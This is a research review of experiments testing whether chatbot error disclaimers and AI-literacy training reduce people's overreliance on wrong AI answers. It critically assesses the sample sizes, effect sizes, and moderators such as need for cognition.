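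Even the average effect varies between experiments. Spearing and colleagues found no effect of ChatGPT's own disclaimer on how much people agreed with a misleading article. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a general warning reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions in one experiment but not in another.

Research on other interventions gives mixed support for moderation. The fact-check study by Lee and Chung had nearly five times as many participants as the Korean experiment, but its result doesn't isolate enjoyment of thinking. An experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing functions also found larger benefits for people with a high NFC. By contrast, Roozenbeek and colleagues found no such differences for their inoculation videos, although they didn't measure NFC. Under the assumptions used here, each of their experiments was large enough to have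 an 80% chance of detecting a b₃ of about 0.17.

### A more convincing test

A better experiment would need at least 1,400 people to have a good chance of detecting a b₃ of 0.15. Noise in the questionnaire raises that number to about 1,750 if the NFC score has a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of its variation reflects real differences between people. Showing that a warning does almost nothing for low-effort users would take even more people, because a non-significant effect isn't enough. About 3,100 people would narrow the confidence interval for someone with an NFC score one standard deviation below average to 0.1 on either side of the estimate.

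The researchers should measure NFC with all 18 statements, preferably some days before the experiment so that the questions don't put people in a thoughtful mood. They should also measure ability and knowledge of the topic, and register in advance which trait they will test and how. They should then randomly assign each person to see or not see a warning like those in real products.

Participants would judge both right and wrong answers, so that the researchers could see whether the warning helped people tell the two apart or only made them more suspicious. The share of wrong answers should be realistic, but this makes the experiment longer, because if the system is wrong 10% of the time, a person sees only four errors in 40 answers. Recording searches and opened links would show whether people with a high NFC checked more after the warning.

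Who takes part also matters. An experiment on warnings would miss the people whose response it was meant to measure if it lost as many low-effort users as Yazan and colleagues' experiment probably did. A company that runs a chatbot could avoid much of this loss by showing the warning to a random half of its users during ordinary use, but it would still have to persuade some of them to fill in the NFC questionnaire.

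## General disclaimers and their effects

General warnings about AI errors helped somewhat in several experiments and made no measurable difference in others. In June 2026, Blanchard and colleagues judged their effects the weakest and most mixed of the measures they reviewed. However, they based this on only three studies, and some of the experiments they left out had more favourable results. Hwang and Jeong's Korean forewarning experiment is the only one known to have tested whether the warning worked better for people with a high need for cognition (NFC).

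### Doubting the right answers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a disclaimer makes people doubt false answers more than true ones. They gave 419 online participants 18 questions with answers written by GPT-3.5. Six answers were correct, six contained a subtle fabrication and six contained a glaring one. For one question, the correct answer was "white", the subtle fabrication was a pale violet hue, and the glaring one was neon green, supposedly a secret kept by space agencies. About half the participants saw the disclaimer "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" with every answer.

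| Type of answer | Average accuracy rating (1 to 5), no warning | With the warning | Recognised as false, no warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Glaring fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered ratings of subtle fabrications by about 0.2 standard deviations (p = 0.026) and of glaring ones by about 0.3 (p = 0.002). It did not significantly change ratings of correct answers (p = 0.67), and the data make a drop of more than about 0.15 standard deviations there unlikely. So these participants became better at distinguishing fabrications from correct answers, rather than just more suspicious of every answer.

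Still, the warned group failed to recognise two-thirds of the subtle fabrications. Warned participants were also no less willing to "like" or share made-up answers, although they clicked "dislike" more often. The survey asked about accuracy after every answer, which chatbots don't do. The fabrications may also have been easier to spot than ordinary AI errors, because the researchers had asked the model to invent them.

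### Logic questions and jars of beans

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, looked at decisions instead of ratings. They recruited 400 online participants to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two jars from photographs. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half bad.

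One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. A fourth group got only the reasoning and had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

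| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting and implicit answers mostly made participants more reluctant to follow any advice. With the disclaimer, they followed less wrong advice and, if anything, more right advice. The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = 0.04). It took participants little extra time, whereas working out an implicit answer took much longer.

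This evidence is weaker than it looks because Bo and colleagues tested three changes on two tasks without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the changes had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one statistically significant result. The share of correct final answers did not differ significantly between the groups.

The disclaimer also didn't improve the ratio on the bean task. Participants who saw it adopted bad estimates wholesale less often (21% of the time instead of 32%), but they may have adopted good ones less often (39% instead of 47%, though this difference wasn't statistically significant). A person can reread a logical argument to look for a flaw, but can't check a bean estimate by counting because some beans are hidden behind others.

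### A chatbot tutor that gave poor advice

The same laboratory had earlier tried disclaimers in a real university course. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computing students a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment on databases. For about half of them, each reply ended with a reminder, in varying words, to check its accuracy. The students first answered a question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

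The tutor happened to be bad at this question, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers, but their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw disclaimers lost 0.05 marks on average, and the others lost 0.14. The difference was about 0.27 standard deviations, close to the effects Nahar and colleagues found, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The researchers say the disclaimers improved performance, which is a little stronger than their data support.

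Students who saw disclaimers also wrote longer messages to the tutor, 26 words on average instead of 22 (p = 0.03). They may have been explaining their own reasoning more. But some students in the course didn't want to be responsible for checking for errors. One wanted a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me", whereas a disclaimer puts that responsibility on the student.

### Learning an AI's mistakes

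People who work with a faulty AI can keep making its mistakes after they stop using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, reports three experiments on whether a warning prevents this. Participants pretended to be doctors and classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled the first 60 images. It labelled 50 correctly but mislabelled all ten that had one particular mix of cells, such as 60% dark and 40% light. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

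In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another read that 80% were correct. The second experiment (198 people) and the third (243 people) used a general warning, on a separate screen before the task, that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often participants misclassified the mix that the AI got wrong.

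| Experiment and group | While the AI was on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no warning | 29% | 19% |
| 1, told that 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1, told that 20% are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3, never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment (p = 0.005). Warned participants made about as few mistakes as the unwarned group on images the AI labelled correctly, so the warning did not lead them to reject its correct labels.

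In the third experiment, warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly, with the AI on or off. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning protected people once the AI was off, because the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who never had the AI, while the warned group did not. They compare two p-values instead of testing the difference between the warned and unwarned groups.

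But the third experiment doesn't refute the second either. Chance could easily explain the difference between their results while the AI was on (p ≈ 0.2). Combining those results gives a best estimate of a modest benefit, a reduction of about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 16).

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. In their first experiment, one group received a message with the error rate and another received the same information as an accuracy rate. The two groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the framing matters.

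Even warned participants did much worse on the mislabelled images than people without AI. That difference overstates the total harm, because the AI helped slightly on another difficult mix. Over all 60 images in the third experiment, participants got about 6% wrong with the AI, whether or not they were warned, and about 3% wrong without it. The task was also so easy that nobody needed help. If an AI is more accurate than its users, warned users could still do better than people working alone.

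Participants' reports suggest that ignorance of the errors wasn't the main problem. In the third experiment, 85% of the warned group and 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Many people knew the AI was sometimes wrong and followed it anyway, so a message saying that AI can be wrong gives such people no new information.

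### Warnings that changed little

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the wording closest to that of a real product. In the study, 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Some also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

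The title overstates the result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students also rarely followed ChatGPT to begin with, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Because Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, switching was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

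*Always Check Important Information!* (2025) reports three experiments on how people judge scientific texts written by AI. Overall, the type of disclaimer did not affect what participants thought of the text. In the third experiment, a basic disclaimer had no effect compared with no disclaimer. Longer disclaimers made the text seem *more* credible, whether they described the AI's strengths or its limitations.

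The largest experiment tested warnings about flattery rather than factual errors. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. The banner above the chat had four versions. One was blank, one said that the chatbot was AI, and one warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth added to that warning that this can harm relationships and well-being.

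The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. They did not significantly change how right people thought they had been in the conflict or how willing they were to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between what people think of an AI and how much it influences them, but the gap may be smaller than they suggest. The explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they reduced perceived objectivity. The confidence intervals extend to about 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

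In a pilot study reported in *Mind Over Machine*, Schneider and Kharlamova (2025) made ChatGPT's disclaimer more prominent. Users took longer to respond and did more to regulate their own thinking, which suggests that some had been overlooking the usual version. The pilot didn't show that they caught more errors.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs about finance, health and AI. The disclaimer was small, bold, in a banner at the top or absent. Its position made no significant difference to how much participants said it influenced them. Their average influence rating was 3.12 out of 5 with no disclaimer and at most 3.40 with one, so these ratings are probably a poor measure of the disclaimer's real influence.

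### The experiments side by side

The last column of the table shows whether each study reports testing how the warning's effect varied with NFC or a similar trait. For three studies, it shows only whether the abstract reports such a test.

| Study | Sample | Task | Wording of the warning | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | NFC or similar trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | 419 online participants | Rating chatbot answers | Answers "may contain inaccurate information" | Rated 0.16 to 0.26 points lower | No significant change | None reported |
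| Bo and colleagues, logic | About 200 in the comparison | Two LSAT questions | "Remember to verify this information" | Followed 44% instead of 56% (p = 0.05) | Followed 71% instead of 66% (not significant) | None reported |
| Bo and colleagues, beans | The same people | Estimating quantities | The same | Fully adopted 21% instead of 32% | Fully adopted 39% instead of 47% (not significant) | None reported |
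| Bo and colleagues, classroom | 199 students | Database question | Varied reminders to check accuracy | Lost 0.05 marks instead of 0.14 (p = 0.06) | Not measured | None reported |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 | 175 students | Classifying images | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% errors instead of 29% | No clear change | None reported |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 2 | 198 online participants | The same | AI systems "are not infallible" | 17% errors instead of 30% | No clear change | None reported |
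| Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | 165 with AI, 78 without | The same | The same | 32% errors instead of 35% (not significant) | No clear change | None reported |
| Kıyak and colleagues | 186 medical students | Ambiguous diagnoses | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | Switching unchanged, with no right or wrong advice | As for wrong answers | None in abstract |
| *Always Check Important Information!* | Three experiments | Judging scientific texts | Basic, or about strengths or limitations | No separate result | No separate result | None in abstract |
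| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 online participants | Discussing a personal conflict | The chatbot may agree "even when you are wrong" | No significant change in the influence of flattery | Not measured | None reported |
| Schneider and Kharlamova | Pilot study | Using ChatGPT | ChatGPT's disclaimer, more visible | No separate result, but longer response times and more self-regulation | No separate result | None in abstract |
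| Todkar | 52 people | Rating short texts | Text "may be inaccurate or incomplete" | No separate result | No separate result | None reported |

Blanchard and colleagues based their verdict on the medical students, the logic and bean tasks, and the experiments by Spearing and colleagues on a misleading article. They did not include the studies by Nahar and colleagues or by Vicente and Matute, where the benefits were clearest. With those added, "mixed" still fits, but "weak" needs a qualification. When researchers measured how people responded to answers that were definitely wrong, the warned group nearly always did at least slightly better, typically by 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations. There is little sign that warnings made people reject right answers, although most of the experiments were too small to rule this out.

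### Why the results differ

Whether participants could find the error best explains these results. They could see the colour of the cells in a tissue image, notice an absurd claim about space agencies, or reread a logical argument. They had no way to find the error when beans were hidden or a case was written to fit two diagnoses. This explanation is incomplete, because the warning had little effect in the third tissue experiment, where the errors were as easy to see as in the second.

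Participants often couldn't follow a disclaimer's recommendation. Bo and colleagues told people to verify the advice but also asked them not to consult outside sources. Their experiment therefore shows how a warning affects people's judgement of an answer on the screen, but it can't show whether a disclaimer prompts them to use a search engine, which may be its main benefit in ordinary use.

Wording seems to matter somewhat. In the flattery experiment, the label identifying a chatbot as AI had no effect, while labels describing a particular fault at least lowered trust. But the disclaimer on the logic questions had one of the better results, though it was as vague as most commercial ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may not feel personally relevant, because people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Users could likewise agree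 that chatbots make mistakes but assume that they themselves would notice one.

The timing of the warning doesn't clearly explain the differences in results. Vicente and Matute showed their general warning once, before the task, and got a clear effect in one experiment but not in the next. Nahar and colleagues repeated theirs beside every answer, and so did the classroom tutor. The medical students saw the notice only after they had committed to a diagnosis, which may have made them reluctant to switch regardless of what it said. But participants on the logic questions had also committed to an answer, and they switched much more often.

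Some people may read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One of Todkar's respondents said that the warning made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence in it. *Always Check Important Information!* found higher credibility after a disclaimer about limitations, which fits this idea. But a disclaimer about strengths had the same effect, so participants may just have trusted a text more when it came with an explanation of the technology. Todkar claims in the title that disclaimers create overconfidence, but supports this mainly with open comments from a small sample.

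Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer usually also advertises the same system as reliable, which may weaken the doubt the disclaimer is meant to create. In an experiment, by contrast, the warning may be the only information participants get about the AI's quality.

### What happens after the thousandth warning

People stop noticing a signal that appears constantly and rarely matters. This is called habituation, or alarm fatigue when the signal is a warning. A disclaimer under every chatbot answer could easily cause alarm fatigue, because most of the answers are right. As AI systems become more accurate, users will see more false alarms for each real error.

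None of these experiments measured habituation. In the study by Bo and colleagues, participants saw the warning with only four pieces of advice, and half finished within ten minutes. Nahar and colleagues showed their warning 18 times, in sessions that typically lasted about 16 minutes. A daily user of a chatbot sees the same line thousands of times. If habituation is strong, the laboratory results are closer to the effect of a new warning than to the effect of a familiar one.

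People in the comparison groups may also be used to disclaimers already. Most chatbot users have seen one before, including many of those whom researchers assigned to see none. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more reminder, and a null result doesn't show that a person's first warning had no effect.

Bo and colleagues propose varying the wording or showing the warning only when errors are especially likely. The first idea resembles the classroom tutor, which wrote a new reminder for each reply, but that study did not compare varied reminders with fixed ones. The second requires a way to predict when the system is likely to be wrong, and makes a general warning more like a specific cue.

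Court filings give rough evidence about long-term use. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by mid-May 2026, and suggest that awareness and general warnings may not be enough when checking is easy to skip. Lawyers have strong reasons to check, and the risk was well known by then. But the database leaves out fabrications that lawyers caught before filing, so it can't be used to measure how often warnings worked.

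### What a small average could hide

A warning can have almost no effect on average and still help some people. If it improved the judgement of the quarter of users with the highest need for cognition (NFC) by 0.3 standard deviations and did nothing for everyone else, the average effect would be only 0.075 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 5,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that, more than twice as many as the largest study here. The average would also be small if some users became more careful while others took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and became less careful.

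The tissue experiments provide some evidence about how much people differ. In the third experiment, unwarned participants followed the AI on 35% of the images it mislabelled. If they had all been equally likely to do so, chance would have given their individual error rates a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 39 points. It would have been 48 if 35% of the participants had followed every wrong label and the rest had followed none. The average therefore mostly combines people who followed the wrong labels nearly every time with people who hardly ever did.

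The warning's effect in the second experiment, a fall of about 12 points, could therefore be a small change in everyone, or it could equally come from one person in eight who stopped following the AI's wrong labels entirely while the others carried on as before. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split between people who always checked a chatbot's answers and people who never did.

It is unknown who those people are. Participants who followed the AI's wrong labels more often also reported more trust in AI for healthcare (a correlation of 0.42 in the third experiment), but they answered that question after the task, and Vicente and Matute did not report whether trust changed the warning's effect. They have published their raw data, as have Ibrahim and colleagues. Researchers could reanalyze the data to see whether the warnings changed a few people a lot or many people a little, but they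 can't determine the role of NFC if nobody measured it.

Weak evidence suggests that some people think harder after a warning without deciding differently. Among the medical students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who were not warned (p = 0.059). Users in the pilot study took longer when the disclaimer was more visible. Both results could come from people who enjoy thinking, or from people who normally put in little effort and had just received a reminder.

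Disclaimers probably help low-effort users less than these samples suggest. Nahar and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under eight minutes, and 59% of those who remained were college students or had a degree. They suggest that their warning may have worked because these participants were unusually good at telling truth from falsehood. Bo and colleagues accepted only online workers with a success rate of at least 98% on earlier tasks, paid them a bonus for right answers and made them attempt every question before they saw the advice. Someone who pastes a question into a chatbot and copies out the reply has not tried to answer the question before seeing the disclaimer.

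## Training people to expect AI errors

A lesson can cover more than a disclaimer, such as which answers to doubt and how to check them. Schools and employers can also require people to attend, which might help users who put in little effort and ignore small print. But only a few trials have compared how trained and untrained people treat AI answers, and none is known to have tested whether people with a high need for cognition (NFC) benefited more from the training.

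### AI literacy as a trait and as a course

People who know a lot about AI may use it differently for reasons other than that knowledge. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar". But the clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning may also have known more about medicine, or been more willing to disagree. To measure a course's effect, researchers have to choose at random who takes it.

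Evaluations of AI training also have to measure what people do afterwards. According to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, evidence on AI training for educators comes mostly from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Assess AI Literacy* that self-reports don't match objective test results, which makes them a poor guide. A course can also raise a literacy score without improving every skill. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a comparison group (55.2 against 51.4), but not significantly higher on recognising persuasion by AI (p = 0.38).

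People who know that AI makes mistakes may still be unable to find them. The students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) knew about hallucinations but tended to rely on intuition instead of checking systematically. Knowing the subject helps more directly. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors were wrong 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for online workers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience gave only partial protection, and a short course on AI can't replace it.

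### A short text for Estonian students

In October 2024 Puppart and Aru gave 36 final-year Estonian school students eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. Students said whether they would use each solution and, if not, chose an answer from four options.

Beforehand, 17 students read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 spent about four minutes on a longer text that also explained how ChatGPT predicts words, where it fails and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. The table gives discrimination and the criterion, calculated from each group's average rates.

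| | Brief introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Criterion, c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

Overall, the students accepted 52.1% of the wrong solutions. The longer text made them reject more correct solutions (p = 0.025) but did not significantly reduce how many wrong ones they accepted. It made them more suspicious without making them better at telling right from wrong, and may have made them worse. If ChatGPT had been right nine times out of ten, students with the same habits would have made a good decision 62% of the time after the longer text and 77% after the brief one.

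These numbers are very uncertain because there were so few students. The 95% confidence interval for the change in wrong solutions accepted runs from a decrease of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13, so the text could have reduced overreliance considerably. The design also exaggerates underreliance. A student who wanted to work out a puzzle before trusting ChatGPT had to decline its solution. The researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options that followed, so a student who then reached the same correct answer could not choose it.

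Rejecting a wrong solution often didn't help either. The students did so 69 times but then chose the correct answer only 22 times (32%). Guessing would have given 25%.

The text may have contained little that was new to the students, since those who read it did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the others (p = 0.58). Reading it also didn't make them take longer to decide. Across both groups, students who spent more time on wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (correlation −0.41), but students who spent more time on right solutions also rejected more of them (0.35).

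Puppart and Aru did not test whether any trait changed the effect. They also excluded five students, about a fifth of those assigned the longer text, for spending less than 30 seconds on it. These are the students most likely to skim a lesson outside an experiment. The researchers don't mention excluding anyone for skimming the brief introduction. If they excluded skimmers only from the longer-text group, the comparison would unfairly favor the longer text.

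Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, although with a simulated AI instead of ChatGPT. The Estonian result is a reason to test how such texts affect people's responses to an AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones, but it doesn't show that the texts can't work.

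### Practice with a chatbot

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried the prompt, judged the answer and revised it if necessary. They could see immediately whether their prediction was right, which the Estonian students could not do while reading.

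Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended, aged about 13 to 15, solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out necessary information, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% | 0.022 |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% | 0.385 |
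| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | < 0.001 |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 0.040 |

The pupils who attended the workshop were also better at judging the chatbot's answers, as their judgements depended more on whether the prompt had been complete (p = 0.012). But their advantage in telling complete prompts from incomplete ones could be due to chance (a d′ of 0.53 against 0.28, p = 0.15). The workshop had a clearer effect on what pupils did about a poor answer. Pupils who asked more follow-up questions wrote better final answers, but only if they had attended, perhaps because the others didn't know what to ask.

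This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial of the same size. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. Classmates also share teachers and lessons, but the analysis treats them as independent, which can make chance differences look significant. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, so a pupil who has learned to ask a chatbot for more detail may only get more detail about a false claim.

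Clerc and colleagues gave pupils questionnaires about their views of AI and their awareness of their own thinking. Neither score was related to how well pupils did on the problems (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04). The researchers do not report whether the workshop helped high scorers more, and they did not measure NFC.

### A checking procedure without prompts

Pupils who ask good questions two days after a workshop may stop within a month. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a larger trial designed to test whether students keep using a decision procedure called TRACE once nobody reminds them of it. The trial involved 480 vocational students in 24 classes in Chongqing, China. A computer randomly assigned each class to one of four groups: AI with TRACE, AI alone, TRACE alone or neither.

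In TRACE, students define the decision, review the evidence, compare the alternatives, weigh the criteria, and then act and update. Over four weekly 45-minute sessions, teachers reduced the prompts for these steps from full instructions to a final cue. Both groups that had trained with AI later judged ten pieces of AI advice without prompts. Some of the advice was sound, and the rest contained a factual error, overlooked a constraint, conflicted with someone's values or lacked necessary information. Students had to respond suitably to the advice, reach a fitting judgement and explain their choice, so they could not score well by rejecting everything.

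The trial ended in August 2026, but its registry entry gives no results. Xiong registered it only after the data were in, which makes it harder for others to confirm that the analysis followed the original plan. Of the 120 students in each group, 114 of those taught TRACE took the advice test, compared with 103 of those who had used AI alone. If the missing students were the least motivated, the test will understate TRACE's effect. The registry lists no plan to test whether NFC or earlier attainment changed the benefit.

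### Consultants and physicians

Consultants who had half an hour of training did worse than untrained colleagues on a problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports the experiment, which the Boston Consulting Group ran with 758 of its consultants in 2023. About half of them had to decide which of a fictitious company's brands had the most growth potential. The researchers had hidden crucial details in interview notes, so that GPT-4 would recommend the wrong brand if a consultant just gave it the files. Consultants without AI chose correctly 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 alone and 60% for those with GPT-4 and training.

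The training described in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) taught consultants how to use GPT-4, showed them an example of it failing at reasoning and warned them against relying on it heavily for problems of this kind. The consultants then practised on a task they had just completed. Candelon and colleagues suggest that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool.

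Trained consultants spent about 26 minutes on the problem and untrained GPT-4 users about 31, which fits this explanation. The difference in accuracy is less certain (p between 0.08 and 0.10). On a set of creative tasks that suited GPT-4, trained consultants scored slightly higher than untrained ones, 5.86 out of 10 against 5.68 (p = 0.014). Perhaps training made people more willing to follow GPT-4 on any task, which would help them where it did well and hurt them where it did badly. Like the change in the Estonian students, this would be a change in criterion rather than discrimination, but in the opposite direction.

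Candelon and colleagues compared consultants by their scores on an earlier task done without AI. On the brand problem, even the best performers did 17% worse with GPT-4. That drop reflects access to GPT-4, and they do not report whether the training affected strong and weak performers differently.

AI errors can still mislead people who have had more training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

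Physicians who received the errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The course may still have helped, because untrained physicians might have scored even lower. But everyone in the trial had taken the course, and so had all 60 physicians in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, so neither trial can measure its benefit. The abstract of the 44-physician trial does not report whether any physician trait made a difference.

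### Whether AI literacy makes people overconfident

Some evidence outside the consulting experiment suggests that knowing about AI makes people overconfident. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 questions from the American law school admission test. They got about 13 right but thought they had got about 17.

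People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Two other parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, were not significantly linked to it. None of the three was related to how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

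The researchers summarise this as people with higher AI literacy assessing themselves less accurately, but that held for only one of the questionnaire's three parts. Participants also rated their own literacy. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overestimate their test scores, and that alone could produce the correlation. The researchers did not train anyone, so the study can't show that courses cause overconfidence.

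Overconfidence doesn't always lead to overreliance. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their own performance relied less on an AI system than people who judged themselves accurately. The effect of overconfidence may depend on what people are overconfident about. Those who overrate their own reasoning could reject good advice, while those who overrate their skill with AI could accept bad advice.

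### Whether training widens the gap

People who enjoy thinking, described as having a high need for cognition (NFC), could benefit more from training because they may be more likely to read the material, learn from it and use it later when nobody is watching. Suppose 90% of people with high NFC read a lesson, 80% of those understand it and 70% of those apply it. About 50% of the group then applies the lesson. If the rates are 75%, 65% and 50% for people with low NFC, about 24% do. Both groups benefit, but the gap between them grows from 15 percentage points at the reading stage to 26 at the application stage.

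*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) uses the term *intervention-generated inequalities* for gaps of this kind. In the experiments it reviews, need for cognition (NFC) mattered mainly when users had to take an extra step, such as asking for an explanation or first deciding on their own. Most advice on checking AI answers also involves an extra step.

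The main reply is that practice can replace motivation. Drivers check their mirrors without enjoying it, and a person who has looked up every citation for a month may continue out of habit. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that checking is largely a habit. A teacher can also make a whole class practise, including pupils who would never choose to. Low-effort users may have more to gain if they accept more errors to begin with.

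The trials differ in too many ways to settle this argument.

| Trial | Training | Practice with AI | Random assignment to training | Did a trait change the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about 4 minutes | None | Yes, by student | Not tested |
| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop, 2 hours | Yes, with immediate results | No, by timetable | Not reported |
| Xiong | Four sessions, 3 hours in all | Yes, in two of the four groups | Yes, by class | No results yet |
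| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | Overview, about 30 minutes | Yes, on one task | Yes, by consultant | Not reported |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Course, 20 hours | Not described | No, everyone trained | Not reported |

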